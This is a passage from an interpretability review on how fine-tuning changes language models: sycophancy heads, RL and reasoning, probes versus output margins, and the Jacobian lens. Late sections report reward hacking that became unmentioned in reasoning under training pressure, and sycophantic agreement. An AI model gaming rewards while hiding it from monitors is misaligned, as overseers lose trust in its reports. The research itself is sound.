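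For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the activations at the current position. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

Chen and colleagues looked for the heads that make this model give up a right answer when the user states a wrong one. They took a single head's output at the last token from a run without the opinion and put it into the run with the opinion. Let Δ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. The head's effect is

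effect = (Δ after replacement − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

Suppose the right answer leads by 3 without the opinion and trails by 2 with it. If replacing one head's output reduces the deficit to 1.5, the effect is (−1.5 + 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.1. An effect of 1 would mean that this head alone accounts for the whole switch.

Attention heads in the first 17 layers bring the user's opinion to the last token, and heads in later layers retrieve the answer. The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice more than the answer itself. Moving an early head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving a late head's output did. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest early heads cut the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user from 100% to 13.5%.

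The researchers then repeated the analysis on the base model. For the late heads, they isolated answer retrieval by swapping the labels of two answers instead of stating an opinion.

| Base and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads among the ten strongest in both versions | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the two versions' effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the fine-tuned model's ten strongest, in the base model | 0.051 | 0.12 |
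| Average effect of the same heads in the fine-tuned model | 0.116 | 0.12 |

The base model already had most of the mechanism for following a stated opinion. Fine-tuning strengthened that mechanism and barely changed how the model retrieved answers, which suggests that a model that follows a user's wrong opinion often still has the right answer available. Switching off a single early attention head restored the right answer on up to 44% of the questions, and lowered accuracy by at most 6 points when the prompt contained no opinion.

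The doubling from 0.051 to 0.116 probably overstates the change. Chen and colleagues picked these ten heads because they were the strongest in the fine-tuned model, so chance would tend to inflate that model's figure. A line fitted to the effects of all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase closer to a third. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because the late heads were chosen the same way and show no such gap.

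The chat template is another possible cause. The prompts for both versions gave the opinion as "The answer is (B)", but only the fine-tuned model's prompt used a template. The effect is measured as a share of each model's own switch, and only on questions where both versions switched, so it doesn't show how much more often the fine-tuned model switches.

### Selecting abilities or adding them

These results fit the hypothesis that fine-tuning mainly selects among abilities the model has already learned. The best-known early statement of this hypothesis is *LIMA* (2023). Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable assistant. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in base training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. Jain and colleagues (2023) found in small models that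 fine-tuning often put a thin "wrapper" over abilities that survived, and that a little more training could bring them back. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how models track which object is in which box. They found that fine-tuned versions used mainly the same components as the base model, but that those components worked better.

This work came before developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Reasoning models solve many problems that their base models usually fail, which looks like a new ability. To check, researchers give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

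1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 per attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model catches up with the reward-trained model when given many attempts, it could already solve the problem, and reward training only made success more frequent.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran this test on Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with rewards from automatic checks, using 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. They also built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, except that the hybrid used the reward-trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. The figures for 256 attempts come from a separate run.

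| Share of problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | 61.6% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% | – |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% | 67.5% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 61.4% |

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the reward-trained model but recovered 90.5% of the gain on a single attempt. Starting with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third. But a few tokens can still reflect a real skill. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%, even though the reward-trained model uses the word often. The improvement came from choosing the right word at the right moment. They note that their results don't settle whether reward training creates new lines of reasoning.

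Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the same idea by changing activations. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into a few kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, pushes it towards that step. The base model then wrote the solution, while the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add and when. This recovered about 76% of the performance gap between base and reasoning models for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions.

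Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while SFT on another model's reasoning teaches it new ones. The evidence for new steps is indirect, since a low figure shows only that the vectors couldn't reproduce the change. In both studies, the trained model still processed the whole text and determined when to intervene, and much of the ability may lie there.

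A more controlled experiment had a similar result. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to do arithmetic with invented symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The researchers used SFT to teach one copy of the model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three were right about 80% of the time on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the copy taught both methods reached at least 95% by learning which method suited which problem. The others levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and neither learned the missing method.

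Part of the case that training creates new abilities is that gains on individual steps multiply across a whole problem. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.17. They trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates for the steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96.

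Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability because a model that fails 128 times in a row is practically unable to solve the problem. By the formula above, though, a model with p = 0.0024 has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. With ten steps instead of five, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 35. At that point, calling the ability new or only more frequent makes little practical difference.

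Some of the evidence for new abilities uses too few attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better in two attempts after reinforcement learning than the original model did in sixteen. But Zhang's reward-trained model matched its base model's sixteen-attempt results in only about four attempts, and its lead still disappeared at 256 attempts.

Results also conflict on whether reward training teaches models to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models went on to solve larger puzzles, including some whose solutions had a structure absent from training. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required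 a new strategy.

Differences in what base models have already learned may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at 128 attempts only when base training had covered a task lightly and the reinforcement learning used problems at the edge of what the model could do. Reinforcement learning can add little if the task is already familiar, and if the task is far too hard, the model never gets a reward to learn from. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise argues that the answer may depend on the base model. The selection hypothesis therefore describes much of fine-tuning, but not all of it. SFT can supply methods that a model lacked, and reward training can make long chains of familiar steps reliable enough to solve problems the model couldn't solve before.

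### Fine-tuned models compress text less well

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at its original training objective, predicting text. Because predicting text amounts to compressing it, this decline can be measured by how well the model compresses ordinary text. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) compared several model families this way and found that fine-tuned versions generally did worse than their base models. Its score divides the space saved by the logarithm of the computation used. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, the score fell from 0.17628 to 0.15995 after fine-tuning.

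The base and fine-tuned models require the same computation, so one can calculate the length of the compressed text from the score. The base model compresses the text to 2.61 bits per token, and the fine-tuned model to about 3.20, or 22% more. The uncompressed text takes about 33 bits per token, so both models still compress it very well.

This makes Chiang's "blurry JPEG" a better description of a base model than of a chatbot. Fine-tuning trains the model to write what an assistant should answer, even where a web page would probably continue differently. A chatbot is therefore a compressed copy of its training text that developers have deliberately altered.

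Fine-tuning tends to concentrate probability on a few options. Misplaced confidence lengthens the code even when nothing is lost, so the extra bits don't show that the model lost information about the text. When Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B's base model at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens its probabilities, it needed 3.17 bits per token instead of 2.87, with the same weights. Testing the fine-tuned model at several temperatures would show how many of the extra bits come from misplaced confidence.

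### What would show a changed world model

Showing that fine-tuning altered a world model, and not just how the model expresses it, requires a domain with known states, and the random-walk taxi network has one. Suppose someone fine-tunes it on a Manhattan in which one street has closed. The network could remove the street from its internal map, or it could keep the street and learn never to output the turn onto it. Beckmann and colleagues' test for streets, based on which intersection's signal grows after a move, could distinguish these two outcomes. If the old neighbour's signal still grows after the forbidden move, the street is still on the map and fine-tuning has changed only the choice of turns.

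Now suppose the street leads to a different intersection. If that intersection's signal grows, and the network also produces routes through it that were missing from the fine-tuning data, then the map itself has changed. The researcher should train new probes for the fine-tuned network, because fine-tuning might store the same map along different directions, and an old probe would then fail even though the map hadn't changed. The researcher should also use edits to confirm that the network uses the new map.

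None of the comparisons above meets this standard for a large language model. Du and colleagues found new representations of facts, but they tested separate statements, not a connected set of states. In Chen's study, fine-tuning changed how strongly an opinion competes with an answer. The work on objects in boxes concerns a changing situation, but fine-tuning improved an existing way of tracking it.

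The orbit experiments, which used a small network, come closer to showing what fine-tuning changed inside the model. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning made a planet's speed and distance harder to decode from the network, so it changed what the network represents and not only its answers. But this looks like damage to the old representation, with no sign that a new one replaced it. Nobody edited the represented speed or distance to test whether the network had been using them.

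## Checking whether an answer reports what the model represents

Comparing a model with its base version shows what fine-tuning tends to change, but for a single suspect answer, checking the model's output probabilities is quicker. A developer can compare the probability of the answer with those of its alternatives, correct for any constant bias towards one of them, and use probes and edits only if something remains unexplained. Without this check, a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may appear to reveal information that was missing from the output when the probabilities already contained it.

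### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small fine-tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The rest differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, usually one that reversed its meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

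A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, even for argument structures it hadn't seen in training. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was visible in the output. Take the margin between the model's scores for the two answers:

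m = score(YES) − score(NO)

A model that must choose between the two words, and always chooses the more likely one, outputs YES whenever m is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model outputs YES for all four, even though both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3.5 would make every answer correct. Qwen3-0.6B showed nearly the same pattern. Its margins had an AUC of 0.887, but their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none of the 1,200 was negative.

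The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 argument structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well, though that requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so changing a single number, the threshold, closed 31 of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe, and only the remaining 9 required access to the activations.

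The gap was much smaller in larger models of the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's for a mundane reason: 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

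Villuri and colleagues also varied the prompt, combining five models, three wordings, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options into 120 configurations. In the 90 with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking of the conclusions changed much less. They report no probe results for this larger set, so we can't tell how much of the gap there could be closed only by using activations. In the other 30 configurations, the labels were arbitrary letters, and the 4B model's margins could rank the conclusions almost perfectly backwards (an AUC of 0.03), which no threshold can correct. Even with meaningful labels, a threshold fitted to one wording worked less well on another, so developers have to refit it for each prompt.

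Chatbot users often can't see these probabilities, and repeating the question won't help when the bias is so strong. Users can also ask the negated question. Qwen3-0.6B still mostly said YES to it, so a user would have seen it answer YES to both a claim and its opposite. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin almost exactly to the threshold and raised accuracy to 81.4%, about as much as fitting a threshold did. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, so written reasoning probably adds computation as well as removing bias.

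In this family, the constant YES seems to come from the model's small size rather than from training that rewards agreement. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B had the same bias, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4B base model had almost none.

The probe's 0.96 also overstates how well the model checks logic. With the premises removed, a probe still reached 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions sound implausible on their own. The best evidence that the model does check logic comes from conclusions altered only by swapping who did what, which kept the words the same. On these, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them.

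### When a probe adds something

On a second task, the model's activations contained more information about the correct answer than its output did. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes moves such as "3 units left", and the model has to judge whether the ant ends at a given point. Every false end point was the true one for some other path, so the model could not judge the answer from the end point alone. With two or three moves, Qwen3-0.6B's margins had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe had 0.70, so the margins accounted for less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, so the activations contained little that a probe could detect.

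Recalling facts may also differ from reasoning logically. Villuri and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2025), who scored candidate answers to factual questions both from activations and from token probabilities, and found a relative gap of 40% between the two.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to detect false statements from activations, Burns and colleagues (2023) looked for a truth direction without using labels, and Orgad and colleagues (2025) reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. The usual objection to truth probes is that they learn something peculiar to their training statements and fail on others. Orgad and colleagues' probes often failed on other datasets, though Laubrock's probes for true and false statements still worked when "not" was added. A developer should therefore test a truth probe on the kind of statement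 in question before trusting it.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something visible in the text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, ten features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as probes did. For the 4B model, under a strict standard of correctness, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models mostly failed by writing sentence fragments, which can be identified without access to activations.

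A strong internal preference for an answer also doesn't make it true. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tracked the odds of "yes" against "no" while Qwen3-4B wrote out short arithmetic problems that ended in a verdict. On average, the odds settled on the eventual verdict 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared. In one task the model was right only 84% of the time, yet the answer it favoured just before the verdict always matched the verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. Some of the tokens in between were fixed layout that the prompt required, and the lead was shorter with cleaner templates. Editing the activations shifted the odds but didn't reliably change the answer.

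### Reading the words a model is ready to say

A probe finds only the property that a researcher trained it to find. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It turns an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either next or later in the text (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

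To build the lens, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 texts and calculated how a tiny change in one layer's activations would change the final layer's, at the same position and at all later ones. Averaging these effects gives one matrix J per layer. For an activation h, the lens computes

softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where U is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, and norm is the model's own rescaling step. The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model say from its effect in one text. In a question about legs, for instance, an activation for "spider" may raise the score of "8", but over many texts it should mostly raise the score of "spider".

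Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

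They also compared the lens with ordinary probes. For 90 questions, they took a probe's direction for the unstated step and split it into a part made of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the predicted one in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the word directions at their normal values, so that it couldn't act through them, the rate fell to 6%. So most of what a probe picks up may have little effect on the answer, even when the probe has found the right concept.

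Another edit changed what the model reported about a passage but not the language in which it continued the passage. After a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Continuing the passage also requires information about its language, so a model's answer about a text can be wrong while the process that writes the text has the right information.

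### The assistant's viewpoint

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a base model and its fine-tuned version. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At that point in the message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the fine-tuned model. In the base model it showed "pain", "now" and "feels", whether the dose was dangerous or normal. In the examples the researchers chose, both models gave similar responses, but only the fine-tuned one strongly represented the assistant's reaction while still processing the user's message.

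In another test, the model's words conflicted directly with its activations. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Then they started its response with the option it had not preferred. Right after the forced choice, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than in the base model, or than when the model was forced to choose an option it did prefer. Yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the forced option, and anyone reading the response would have taken that option for its usual preference. The researchers didn't test the effect of removing the "BUT", so we can't tell whether it is more than a trace of the conflict.

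### What the lens misses

The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and it lists them, for example "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they are related. This is a serious limitation when looking for a world model, which consists largely of relations between states.

Anthropic published invited comments from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found them convincing. He expects the lens to suggest hypotheses during an investigation, but also to miss important things and give many false positives. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They called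 the finding a landmark, but wanted better evidence that concepts enter the model's workspace in the all-or-nothing way they do in people.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) tested the lens on two open models that moved an agent through a grid. The lens alone predicted the next move correctly 27% of the time for one model and 33% for the other, compared with 25% for guessing. It was more useful for choosing which positions to probe. For one of the models, a linear probe reached 80% accuracy at the positions where the lens gave direction words the most probability, and 61% at random positions. A probe may still find a concept that doesn't appear in the lens.

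### Training that changed the words

Training can also widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. The clearest case is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning, and looked for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

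If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen slightly, from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change in wording. It was one small run, though, and Google's figures come from texts and solutions, so they don't show whether the model still represented the hack internally when it didn't mention it.

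Training a model on words can change more than its wording. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical reflections when asked, partway through a task, to reflect on what it was doing. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" from its activations, the score rose to 0.22. The training had changed the model's activations, and through them its behaviour, even though the model wrote no ethical reflections in the test. Whether a penalty or a reward changes more than the wording therefore has to be tested in each case.

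### What a model says about itself

Training shapes a chatbot's reply about whether it has a world model, as it shapes any other output. A developer may have trained the model on responses that deny having a world model, or raters may have preferred modest replies without being able to check them against the activations. If a model would say "I only predict words" whether or not it tracked the state of a chess game, the statement isn't evidence either way.

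A self-report is informative if it changes when the internal state changes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with concept injection, adding the direction for one word to the model's activations across the user's message. They told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it noticed. When the word was "lightning", the model named it when describing the thought, and not earlier in its response. The model reported the added concept about 54% of the time. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that did most to relay such concepts between positions cut this to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't lower it. The reports therefore depended on a specific route from the activations to the answer.

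But naming an implanted concept is easier for the model than detecting whether one was implanted. When the researchers implanted nothing and started the response with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt, so the word reflected something in its activations, even though the researchers hadn't implanted it.

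Models' reports of how they reached an answer seem to be less reliable than their reports of a single concept. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model's account of how it added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it used. A model's claim to have a world model is closer to a report of how it reached an answer, since it concerns how the model's states relate to one another and what the model uses them for.

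Asking the model about a particular state and then testing the reply is more useful. Suppose the model says it is tracking the key in a story and that the key is in the drawer. A researcher could edit the activations so that they represent the key as being in the coat, then ask again and let the story continue. If the model now says "coat" and the character goes to the coat, the report and the story probably draw on the same internal state. If the model says "coat" but the character still opens the drawer, the report comes from something the model doesn't use to tell the story, as when it called the passage French and went on writing in Spanish.
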